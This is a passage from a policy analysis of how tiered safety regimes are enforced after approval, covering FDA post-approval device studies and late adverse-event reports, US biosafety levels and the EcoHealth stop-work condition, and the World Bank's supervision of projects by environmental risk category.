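The review's appendices also show that the two sources disagreed about which studies were finished. The files contained final results for six studies and lead reviewers described five as complete, but only one study was in both groups. Of the other five with final results on file, four were still under way according to the reviewers, and the data in the fifth were potentially fraudulent. Some results may have arrived in the few months between the two checks, but that can't explain why reviewers thought studies with final results were still running.

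Some of the deadlines were also impossible to enforce. A reviewer gave one due date as six months after the start of the trial, so a manufacturer that never started the trial would never be late. Approval letters warned that breaking the conditions would invalidate the approval, but the FDA had never revoked an approval for that reason. Reviewers complained that manufacturers complied poorly and that the FDA lacked the authority to make them comply. They also complained that the FDA's failure to act weakened manufacturers' incentive to do the studies properly.

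When the studies did produce results, regulators sometimes acted on them. Reviewers reported six such cases, including four changes to a device's label and one medical alert. A manufacturer that doesn't finish its study may leave doctors without a warning they need.

The FDA responded to the review before it was published. It moved responsibility for the studies from the office that approves new devices to the one that monitors devices on sale, hired three epidemiologists to help design and track studies, and set up an electronic system to identify overdue reports. The 45 studies predate these changes, so their completion rate doesn't show what the rate is now.

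The FDA's *Procedures for Handling Post-Approval Studies Imposed by Premarket Approval Application Order* (2022) now recommends that manufacturers enrol the first patient within 6 months of the FDA approving the study plan, a fifth of the patients within 12 months, half within 18 and all within 24. The FDA intends to judge progress against the schedule in the original approval order and to change that schedule only in limited circumstances, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to get back on schedule by moving the deadline.

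FDA's *Post-Approval Studies Program* describes a public database of individual studies, which the agency updates every Sunday. It shows each study's status, such as ongoing, delayed, completed or terminated, and whether the manufacturer's reports came in on time. In 2002, the FDA's own staff could find out far less. But the "delayed" label disappears when a study that fell behind in one phase catches up in the next, so a count of delayed studies on a given day would miss earlier delays. "Terminated" can mean either that the manufacturer no longer sells the device, or that it could not do the study and the FDA gave up on it.

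### Surveillance orders and penalties

The FDA can also order a study of a device that is already on sale, under section 522 of the federal device law. FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022) explains when. The device must be in class II or III and meet at least one of four criteria:

- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
- doctors are expected to use it widely in children;
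- it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- it sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to begin. All five companies that could still sell metal-on-metal hips in 2016 had approved plans, according to ORTHOWORLD. However, approval is only an early step and gives patients no information about how long their implants will last.

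A device's class matters less for follow-up after sale than for testing before it. Under section 522, the FDA can order a study of a class II implant that reached the market without a clinical trial, just as it can for a class III implant. Neither has to be studied under that section unless the FDA orders it.

The penalties are heavy on paper. A manufacturer that ignores a section 522 order commits a prohibited act, and the FDA can pursue seizure of the product, a court injunction, prosecution or fines. If a manufacturer fails to complete a study required at approval, the FDA can start to withdraw the approval. It can also issue a section 522 order, and ignoring that order exposes the manufacturer to the other penalties. There is much less evidence that the FDA uses these powers. Brown and colleagues found no revoked approvals, and the two 2022 guidance documents describe the penalties but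 give no figures on their use.

### Thirty days to report harm

The duty to report harm applies to every class. When a manufacturer learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned, it normally has 30 days to tell the FDA. The limit is five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Each report should give the date the manufacturer learned of the event, so researchers can check how promptly companies report. They might one day be able to do the same with the incident-reporting deadlines that some laws now set for AI developers.

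*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) did this for 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers, covering September 2019 to December 2022. The table gives the results as published in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

| Time from the manufacturer's notification to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
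|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

According to the journal's announcement, over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late. Manufacturers met the deadline for 84 percent of the reports with usable dates, but two-thirds of the late reports reached the FDA more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event.

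Companies seem to have reported the most serious events more promptly. About 7 percent of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent were late for class III devices, the highest-risk class, compared with 6.9 percent for class I, the lowest.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of all late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The difference between classes may therefore largely reflect which classes those few products happen to be in, so it does not establish that a high class makes manufacturers careless. The figures do show that manufacturers as a group do not report more punctually when the device is riskier.

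The study also can't count events that manufacturers never reported. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, mentions the case of Philips, which in 2021 recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had collected thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Until a company sends such reports, they don't appear in the database, so its record looks better than that of a company that sends them late.

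### Slow enrolment and old service records

Manufacturers have explanations for both kinds of delay. Studies after approval can run late because too few patients join. Patients can already get an approved device from their own doctor, so they have less reason to join than before approval. The FDA accepts that this happens. In its 2022 guidance, it asks manufacturers to explain slow enrolment and lists efforts that count in their favour, such as contacting more doctors and removing obstacles for patients. But slow enrolment doesn't excuse a manufacturer that never starts its study, and a company that agrees on a schedule before approval can object then if the schedule is unrealistic.

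Manufacturers may report late because they learn of events long afterwards. They may also need time to verify events and gather information, as the researchers quoted in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025), by Healthcare Purchasing News, accept. But the study looked at initial reports, so a company that reported on time and sent further details later would not count as late. An investigation would also have to be unusually slow to explain a delay of more than 180 days.

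BD, which makes infusion pumps and had among the most late reports, gave MedTech Dive a more specific answer. It said that after an inspection in March 2020, it had reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found there. It said the reports did not come from customer complaints it had held back.

If this is right, BD went wrong when it classified the records. It had information about faulty devices but had not recognised the faults as events it had to report. The inspection worked as it should, but it made BD's punctuality figures worse. A competitor that never searched its old service records would have better figures in the same study.

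BD's case also shows that whether a report is late depends on when the company counts itself as aware of the event. A report filed two years after a technician writes down a fault is extremely late if the 30 days begin with that note, but it can be on time if they begin when a specialist reads the record and recognises the problem. The researchers had to use the dates that manufacturers supplied, and they list misreported dates among the study's limitations. They have no evidence that companies chose later dates to look punctual, but a company could avoid the trigger by doing so.

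Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA send warning letters, followed by enforcement, and require a notification date on every electronic report. They also suggest it could publish a list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports. The last two proposals look cheap, and a required date would deal with the 685,094 reports that nobody can now classify. Enforcement is also more practical than the total number of late reports suggests, because a few manufacturers are responsible for so many of them that the FDA could start with three companies.

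### Why class counts for more before sale

A manufacturer earns nothing from a new device until the FDA decides on it, so it has a strong reason to supply the data the class requires. After sale, the device stays on the market while a study runs late or a report goes unsent. To enforce the requirements, someone at the FDA has to notice, decide to act and win any dispute that follows. The old class III types fit this explanation too, because they were the only group that could enter the market if the FDA did nothing, and it took decades to deal with them. Once the rule for metal-on-metal hips changed so that companies without approval had to stop selling, the requirement no longer depended on anyone pursuing those companies.

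Withdrawing an approval is also a clumsy penalty for an unfinished study. It takes a possibly useful device away from new patients and does nothing for those who already have one implanted. Manufacturers know this, which makes the threat less convincing.

The European Union had a similar problem when it tightened its system. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation moved some devices, including surgical mesh, into the highest class, and required devices already on sale to obtain new certificates, in most cases by May 2024. By early 2023 many devices still lacked certificates, and enforcing the deadline could have left hospitals short of them. The EU extended the deadline for manufacturers that applied in time, to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices (class III and many implantable devices) and to the end of 2028 for most others. Both groups could stay on sale while they waited for certificates.

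## Do biological laboratories do what biosafety levels and stop-work conditions require?

Most experiments with dangerous microbes don't need advance approval from a federal agency, unlike most class III medical devices, which the FDA must approve before they can be sold. The institution that wants to do the work usually assigns the biosafety level itself, and the government learns how the work went largely from the institution's own reports.

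### What the four levels require

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each adds precautions to the one below. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | An ordinary laboratory with basic hygiene rules |
| 2 | Cause human disease of moderate severity, such as salmonella | Restricted access, trained staff, and enclosed cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
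| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Entry through two sets of doors, air that flows inward, and health monitoring of staff |
| 4 | Often fatal, with few or no treatments, such as Ebola | A separate building or sealed zone, and full-body suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets |

The scientist in charge normally proposes a biosafety level after assessing the microbe and the planned work, and the institution's biosafety committee reviews the proposal. The same microbe can need level 2 for one task and level 3 for another, so the choice of level is partly a matter of judgement.

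### Law, guidance and grant conditions

The strictest duties come from the select agent rules, which are federal law. They cover several dozen microbes and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. An organization must register before it can possess any of them, and its staff must pass a security check. Government inspectors visit, and the organization must report any theft, loss or release.

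Most other duties depend on who pays for the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires institutions it funds to follow its guidelines for work with genetically modified material, according to its comparison of current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). The CDC's biosafety manual is advisory, but at least one NIH grant for coronavirus research required the recipient to follow it. A privately funded laboratory that works with an unlisted microbe may be subject to neither the select agent rules nor the NIH guidelines.

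The guidelines set stricter reporting rules at higher biosafety levels. Institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations. They must immediately report overt exposures at level 2, and both overt and potential exposures at levels 3 and 4.

### Inspections and incidents

The annual reports of the Federal Select Agent Program for the late 2010s show about 250 registered organizations and roughly 200 reported releases a year. A release can be a spill outside a safety cabinet or an incident in which a worker may have been exposed, and very few led to illness. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the laboratories report on themselves and nobody knows how much work they do. A laboratory may have many reports because its staff report small spills.

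In 2009, GAO reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories (levels 3 and 4) the United States had. In 2017, it found that the select agent program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, some of which belonged to the agencies that ran the program. It also found that inspections might not focus on the riskiest activities, partly because the program had never formally assessed which activities those were.

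Some of the most serious failures occurred when staff wrongly believed a microbe was dead. A dead sample can go to a laboratory with fewer precautions, so declaring it dead amounts to moving it down a tier. In June 2014, a level 3 laboratory at the CDC in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to lower-level CDC laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead. The agency first announced that about 75 staff might have been exposed, but nobody became ill. The CDC's investigation found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work. The agency then stopped transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories while it reviewed their procedures.

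A year later, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax in samples it believed to be dead. GAO reported in 2016 that the shipments had gone to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. The receiving laboratories had no reason to take level 3 precautions, and nobody raised an alarm in those years because of a faulty check. The select agent program knew of 10 incidents of this kind from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The program did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents on its reporting form, so the total may be too low.

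Two incidents at the University of Wisconsin–Madison show how promised precautions compared with what staff did. Both involved H5N1 bird flu viruses altered in the laboratory, and the journalist Alison Young reconstructed them from university and NIH records. In November 2013, a contaminated needle pricked a researcher's finger. The university had told NIH that it would isolate an exposed worker in a dedicated place, but it sent the researcher home to quarantine. After NIH objected, the university agreed to quarantine people somewhere other than their homes in future.

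In December 2019, a trainee's air hose came loose during work with infected animals. The university decided that no exposure had occurred, ended the trainee's quarantine, and did not tell NIH until February 2020. The guidelines require immediate notice of a potential exposure at this level so that NIH can examine uncertain cases too, but the university decided the question itself before notifying NIH. The problem in 2019 was how the university classified the incident, whereas in 2013 it recognised that the trigger had been met but took a weaker action than it had promised. Nobody was infected in either case.

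### EcoHealth's offer to stop

The closest historical parallel to an if-then commitment comes from a grant for research on bat coronaviruses. In May 2014, NIAID, the NIH's infectious-disease institute, awarded the five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how animal diseases spread to people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work, including the experiments with hybrid viruses.

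That October, the White House paused federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes the events that followed. HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH.

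In May 2016, NIAID staff noticed that EcoHealth planned to create hybrids of different coronaviruses. They wrote that this might fall under the pause and asked for more information. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous. He also proposed that if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the original virus (one log), EcoHealth would immediately stop all experiments with it, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. In July, NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made his proposal a condition of the grant.

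The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments*, which drew on congressional staff's notes on the correspondence, found the grant's wording strikingly similar to Daszak's. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and critic of such research, compared the arrangement to a teacher letting a student write and grade their own homework.

The benchmark itself does not look lax, however. The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric had proposed it for his own grant, and according to the inspector general, a one-log increase had served as a criterion for starting a second review. A funder may well need a specialist's help to decide what result would be alarming. The condition was weak because it did not specify how to measure growth, what sample size to use or when in the experiment to make the comparison.

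Its wording also changed from year to year, as HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum*, the 2025 decision that barred EcoHealth from federal funding, shows.

| Award notice | What it required if growth exceeded one log |
|---|---|
| 2016, for year 3 | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017, for year 4 | Nothing, because NIH left the condition out by mistake |
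| June 2018, for year 5 | Notify NIAID immediately; further research might need review by HHS |
| July 2019, renewal | Nothing, because NIAID decided the review policy did not apply to the new work |

HHS maintains that the 2016 condition applied until the original grant period ended in May 2019. But the year 4 notice omitted the condition, and the year 5 notice contained no order to stop. The year 5 notice also changed the comparison from the virus used to build the hybrid to "wild type strains", meaning naturally occurring ones.

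### Two progress reports

EcoHealth had agreed to the stop-work condition, but the Wuhan institute was doing the experiments. Daszak testified that EcoHealth expected the institute to report unexpected growth and also reviewed the results itself. NIH later found that their contract lacked required clauses giving EcoHealth access to the institute's records and binding the institute to the terms of the federal award.

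The reports to NIAID did not always contain enough information to apply the condition. A 2024 staff report by House Oversight Democrats notes that EcoHealth's year 3 report gave the growth rate of the hybrids but not of the original virus, so nobody could calculate the ratio from it. A later paper by the Wuhan researchers included the missing figure, which showed that growth had stayed within the limit.

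The year 4 report, which EcoHealth submitted in April 2018, described an experiment in which hybrids exceeded the original virus by more than one log on days 2, 4 and 6, though the gap had closed by day 8. EcoHealth sent no separate notice, and Daszak later said that nobody at NIH had asked for clarification or a second review. In July 2018, NIAID again decided that the research did not need HHS review and cited the notification condition as the safeguard if a virus grew too fast.

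The year 5 report was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system that July but did not submit it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the deadline, but the inspector general found no sign that NIH followed up until it sent a letter in July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report 11 days later, on 3 August 2021, so an earlier letter might well have worked too. NIH gave EcoHealth two new grants, in June and September 2020, while the report was overdue.

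When NIH staff finally read the report, they concluded that an experiment had probably exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately. NIH and outside scientists say the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

EcoHealth argued that it had given notice by including the results in its year 4 report. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual progress report was not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had defined the process or the deadline. NIAID staff told congressional investigators they understood "immediate" to mean one or two business days. The auditors recommended that NIH define the term, and NIH agreed to do so.

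### Was the threshold crossed?

EcoHealth disputed that the results triggered the condition at all, and it had several arguments.

- The Wuhan researchers had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include dead virus. Daszak called this only a rough measure of growth. The Democratic staff replied that the condition named no method, and that EcoHealth could have insisted on a better one. If an imprecise measurement excused a grantee, they added, others could avoid such conditions by measuring badly.
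- The difference in the year 4 results was temporary. An NIAID program officer agreed that it therefore did not count. Baric disagreed and testified that he would have stopped the experiment and notified NIH. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson told The Intercept that viral growth always levels off, so a comparison at the end would miss the difference.
- Too few mice were involved for a statistically significant result. Baric testified that three per group could be enough, and the year 5 experiment appears to have used at least seven. The condition did not mention statistical significance.

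The staff report's argument fits the wording of the condition better, since the condition contained none of the exceptions that EcoHealth later relied on. But if the program officer responsible for the grant thought a temporary rise was acceptable, an immediate phone call in 2018 might have changed nothing.

Another dispute was whether the year 4 and year 5 reports described one experiment, whose result EcoHealth had disclosed in 2018, or two, in which case experiments had continued after a result that should have stopped them. Daszak said there was only one, relying on an assurance the Wuhan institute gave after the pandemic began. The year 5 report says the researchers "continued with" such experiments, and its chart covers 14 days, while the earlier chart covers 6. NIH's experts thought it more likely than not that there were two experiments.

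The original laboratory notebooks could have settled this. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and January 2022, and EcoHealth forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute, but NIH never received them. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had asked for the records 18 months after ordering it to stop paying the institute. The inspector general accepted that the pandemic had made cooperation harder, but said federal rules still required EcoHealth to ensure access to the records.

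The inspector general did not assess whether the virus's growth had exceeded the limit or whether NIAID had been right to exempt the research from the pause, because the office considered these questions beyond its scope and expertise. It could establish that a report was 22 months late without answering them. An auditor with this remit can check deadlines and paperwork but must rely on others to determine whether a limit was exceeded.

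### Suspension and debarment

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, six years after the year 4 report and almost three years after the late report arrived. In January 2025, HHS debarred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension. The usual maximum is three years. EcoHealth cannot receive federal awards until May 2029 unless an agency grants an exception. HHS had already debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023.

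Besides the growth limit, the decision cites the late report, the missing notebooks, the claim that there was only one experiment, and EcoHealth's explanation for the delay. EcoHealth said NIH's system had locked it out in July 2019, but NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days before it submitted the report. HHS also lists the failure to report excess growth immediately as a breach. Its summary of the evidence is inconsistent about whether growth definitely exceeded the limit. One passage says the experiment had "possibly yielded" growth above the limit, while others, based on NIH's referral and a congressional report, say that it did.

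EcoHealth replied that it had dismissed Daszak and tightened its reporting procedures, and that it would no longer conduct or fund research that recombines viruses. It also offered to accept an independent monitor. The HHS official who made the decision said these changes had come too late to be believable.

The penalty was severe, but it came far too late to affect the experiments. It fell only on the grantee and its partner in Wuhan, although NIH had omitted the condition from one award, left "immediate" undefined and failed to follow up on the overdue report.

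### Federal review of enhanced pathogens

NIAID's decisions about EcoHealth also determined whether anyone outside the institute would review the research. In December 2017, HHS replaced the funding pause with a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning potentially pandemic microbes that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful. Under the framework, the funding agency refers a project to HHS if researchers can reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use such a microbe. A group of specialists from different fields then weighs the risks and benefits and advises whether to fund the project.

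Very few projects reached the review panel. HHS had disclosed three by 2021, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, says the panel only ever reviewed "a handful" of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The low number alone doesn't show whether few researchers propose such work or funding agencies rarely refer it.

Some evidence suggests that the criteria were part of the problem. In January 2023, GAO found that HHS had not set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funding agencies could interpret the term differently. GAO warned that risky research might go ahead without appropriate oversight, and recommended that HHS work with the agencies to develop a standard.

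NIAID's procedure was for staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a proposal to its internal committee, which could then refer it to HHS. NIAID did not refer any of the three EcoHealth grants in the audit to HHS. For one grant awarded in 2020, staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen, asked EcoHealth for more information and decided that the work did not qualify. They did not send the proposal to the committee, but they added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if specified results occurred.

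A stop condition can sensibly supplement a review, because nobody can predict every result. For EcoHealth's research it replaced the review, so safety depended on the researchers recognising and reporting the trigger. Jesse Bloom, a virologist quoted by The Intercept, saw a contradiction in EcoHealth justifying its study of these viruses by saying that they could cause a pandemic, then arguing that the government should not regulate them as potential pandemic pathogens. NIH defended supporting this kind of research by arguing that failing to prepare for the next pandemic is also very risky. That is a reason to fund some of the research, but it doesn't explain why so little of it went to the panel.

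### The rules since May 2025

A broader policy on risky biological research, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

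The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines this as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of several listed outcomes. The list has seven outcomes, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), including making a microbe more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines. The policy also bans funding for research in or involving countries or entities of concern, and restricts research in countries with inadequate oversight.

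Some of the changes address weaknesses in the EcoHealth case. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, says the researcher, the institution and the funding agency must each review a project and attest that it is not prohibited. These reviews add little protection if each party relies on the one before it. An independent body will also evaluate potentially dangerous research, so the decision will no longer rest only with the funder's own staff.

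The definition may also be hard to apply. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research. This makes it harder to avoid oversight by working with an unlisted microbe, but it leaves more to judgement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour stricter regulation fear the vague wording could cause confusion.

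The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a microbe that meets the definition.

Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance, and both deadlines had passed by late November 2026. The July notice keeps projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until its own implementation requirements are in place. Government delay therefore prolongs the pause on flagged research, whereas FDA delay let manufacturers keep bringing old class III devices to market.

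NIH is also revising its general biosafety rules, which currently cover genetically modified material. A draft published in August 2026 would extend them to all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease, in the biomedical laboratories of institutions NIH supports. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, renewed every four years, and report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including a potential exposure. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the existing rules remain in force until NIH adopts a final version.

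## Do development banks watch their high-risk projects more closely?

Like NIH, the World Bank funds work that others carry out. It lends to governments for projects such as roads, dams and clinics. Its staff then check that the borrower protects local people and the environment as agreed, which the Bank calls supervision. Staff supervise projects in every tier, so the quality of supervision can be compared across tiers.

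The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) made this comparison for projects approved in fiscal years 1999 to 2008. The group reports to the Bank's board rather than to management. Its report also covers two sister organizations, IFC, which lends to private companies and buys shares in them, and MIGA, which insures private companies' investments against political risks.

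### Categories A, B, C and FI

At the time, the Bank sorted projects into four categories. The remaining 14 percent of projects had no category.

| Category | Expected harm | Share of projects | Main requirement before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | 9% | A full environmental impact assessment and management plan, and a plan for any people who would be displaced or any indigenous peoples affected |
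| B | Limited to the site and easier to deal with | 44% | A narrower assessment |
| C | Little or none | 29% | Usually nothing beyond the initial screening |
| FI | Depends on how a local bank or fund invests the money | 4% | Rules that the local bank or fund agrees to apply to the projects it chooses |

During construction, the borrower carried out the plan, and the category largely determined who at the Bank supervised the work. Each world region's specialist adviser kept oversight of all category A projects, and of any B and FI projects that seemed likely to cause serious social harm or damage the Bank's reputation. The Bank left supervision of the rest to the unit that managed the project, such as transport or health. Management set aside money for environmental and social specialists during project preparation, but not for supervision afterwards.

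These rules did not apply to policy loans, which support a government's reforms rather than a particular project, so the evaluators left them out.

### How well staff supervised each category

The evaluators randomly sampled 252 projects in categories A, B and FI, about 18 percent of the total. They rated each project from its files and checked the results against staff surveys, interviews and visits to selected projects. They judged supervision by whether qualified environmental and social specialists had taken part, whether staff ratings of the project matched the evidence, and whether anyone had monitored the results, giving more weight to the last two.

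Staff had supervised about four-fifths of category A projects well, but supervision was inadequate in more than a third of projects across the whole sample. For category B, the evaluators put the figure at between a third and a half. Staff often gave these projects unrealistically good ratings or did little or no monitoring.

Preparation was much better, with 85 percent of projects satisfactory. The Bank's own managers were also more satisfied with preparation than with supervision, by 76 to 52 percent for environmental work and 65 to 41 percent for social work. As with medical devices, the requirements seem to have had more effect before approval, while the borrower still needed something from the Bank.

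The reports that staff wrote when projects ended also differed by category. About a fifth of the reports on category A projects and half of those on category B lacked adequate information on how the environmental and social measures had worked. This gap came almost entirely from reporting on environmental results, which was adequate for 81 percent of category A projects and 48 percent of category B. Reporting on resettlement and indigenous peoples was adequate for 78 percent of projects in both categories, although with only 27 projects in each, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

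The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group suggests that the two social policies did better because they gave staff more explicit instructions on what to monitor and report. If so, clear instructions may have helped category B projects more than a higher category would have. They may also take less work, since a higher category requires a fuller assessment and extra clearances.

### What the gap between A and B shows

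Category A projects came with the regional adviser's oversight, stricter disclosure and more public attention, and their loan agreements were more likely to make the environmental and social measures legally binding. Bank management disputed the last point, saying the sample was too limited to show how often category B agreements included such terms. Because category A brought several changes at once, the comparison can't show which of them improved supervision.

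Some of the difference may come from loan size and region rather than the category. Category A projects were more common among large loans, and they made up 23 percent of projects in East Asia and the Pacific, the region with the best supervision, compared with 9 percent overall. They were therefore more likely to have large budgets and capable regional offices, which might have supervised them well whatever their category.

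But category A projects are harder to supervise. Staff have far more to check on a dam that displaces thousands of people than on a new clinic, so equal effort would probably have produced worse ratings for category A. Its ratings were better, which suggests that staff put more work into these projects.

It is less certain that the extra work reduced harm. The evaluators could confirm for only about two-thirds of the sampled projects that borrowers had limited the damage. They marked a project down if its files contained no supporting evidence, so a low score could mean that people were harmed or that nobody had recorded what happened. Category A projects had better records, which gave them an advantage.

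### MIGA's unvisited projects

MIGA had a much smaller staff and concentrated its monitoring even more on the top category. Among sampled projects insured for more than two years, it had monitored all four in category A but only four of the twelve in category B.

Its staff visited eight projects and found high-risk problems, mostly to do with resettlement, in all four category A projects and two of the four category B projects. If MIGA picked the category B projects that looked most worrying, the other eight were probably safer. But nobody at MIGA had checked, and even a much lower rate would leave some serious problems undiscovered.

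Monitoring can also come too late to help. MIGA insured a power line in Africa without requiring a resettlement plan, although its staff had found that the line would affect more than 200 homesteads. MIGA first made a monitoring visit four years later and found that most of the resettlement and compensation cases had been handled badly. The company promised to put this right. Two years later, it had settled a few important claims, but most of the other claimants had moved away and nobody could trace them.

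IFC relied heavily on companies' annual reports on their own performance, but it had received satisfactory reports for only half of the 28 projects old enough to judge. In six of the 28, IFC had not monitored the action plan that the company had agreed to carry out as a condition of the investment.

### Were projects in the right category?

Between fiscal 1999 and 2008, category B grew from 37 to 51 percent of the World Bank's projects, while category C shrank by more than half. The evaluators found no change in the kinds of project that would explain this shift. Many project leaders thought staff were choosing the higher category to protect themselves. By the Bank's own norms, 15 projects in the sample were categorized too high and only one too low.

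By that standard, the Bank almost never under-classified projects. The evaluators found more under-classification when they scored projects on the risks themselves. For 97 completed projects in categories A and B, they rated how many people or how large an area was affected, how severe the effects were, how long they would last and how sensitive the place or population was. A project that displaced more than 1,000 people, for example, got the top score for size. Of the 28 projects with high or nearly high risks, 8 were in category B.

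The evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, because they could use supervision records as well as the documents available at approval. But a project's category also depended partly on its sector. In a statistical model, a project with moderately high environmental and social risks had a 56 percent chance of being in category A if it was an infrastructure project and a 15 percent chance if it was not. Staff seem to have treated large construction works as dangerous in themselves, which made it easier to overlook serious risks in other kinds of project. Region made no significant difference once the model controlled for risk and sector.

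The model did not test whether political influence or pressure to lend affected the categories. The evidence on pressure comes from a staff survey, in which almost a fifth of the Bank's project leaders said they had seen a team change a project's scope or design to keep it out of category A, which meant more scrutiny and higher costs. Some of these changes may have been trigger avoidance, where the team only rearranges the project on paper, for instance by splitting it into parts. Others may have reduced the project's harm, which is what the category is meant to encourage, for instance by rerouting a road so that it no longer displaces a village. The survey did not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

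IFC staff described pressure from investment departments to choose category B over A because B was faster. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group judged that the World Bank would probably have assigned category A to 10 of the 37 category B projects in its IFC sample and to 5 of MIGA's 21 category B projects. Another development bank that helped finance one of those five MIGA projects had put it in category A.

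IFC appears to have followed its own procedures in these decisions, so its standards differed from the World Bank's. The lower category may still have affected IFC's reviews. IFC's review before investing was satisfactory for both category A projects in the sample, but for only three of six category B projects that the World Bank would have put in a higher category because of their sensitive effects, such as those on indigenous peoples or natural habitats.

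Pressure was clearer in two IFC investments in agricultural trading in Southeast Asia. IFC put them in category C because it regarded them as trading facilities, although the companies bought directly from their own plantations. After nongovernmental organizations, smallholders and indigenous groups complained in 2007, IFC's ombudsman concluded that commercial pressures had dominated the assessment and that the required environmental and social reviews had not taken place. IFC accepted the findings on the category and the supply chains, and the World Bank Group's president suspended public investment in the commodity the companies traded until the industry had a common approach.

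### Attention to the middle tier

Bank management broadly accepted the evaluation. It agreed that supervision of medium- and low-risk projects needed to improve and acknowledged that its success with the riskiest projects may have come "at the expense of applying staff time and budget resources" to the others.

Whether this was a bad trade-off depends on how much harm a poorly supervised category B project can do. If the sample's rates held for all projects approved in the ten years, staff supervised about 45 category A projects and between 370 and 550 category B projects poorly. For the two groups to cause equal harm, the average poorly supervised project in category A would have to do roughly ten times as much damage as the average one in category B. That is conceivable because category A includes large dams. It is less likely if more than a quarter of the most dangerous projects are in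 category B, as the evaluators' risk scores suggest.

The Bank's Inspection Panel investigates complaints from affected people, and most of the rule violations it found also dated from project design, when assessment was poor or there was too little consultation, for example. About a fifth occurred during implementation. This supports the Bank's emphasis on preparation, at least for the projects that people complained about. But people can complain only if they know that the Bank is involved and how to reach the panel, and people near a small project are probably less likely to know this.

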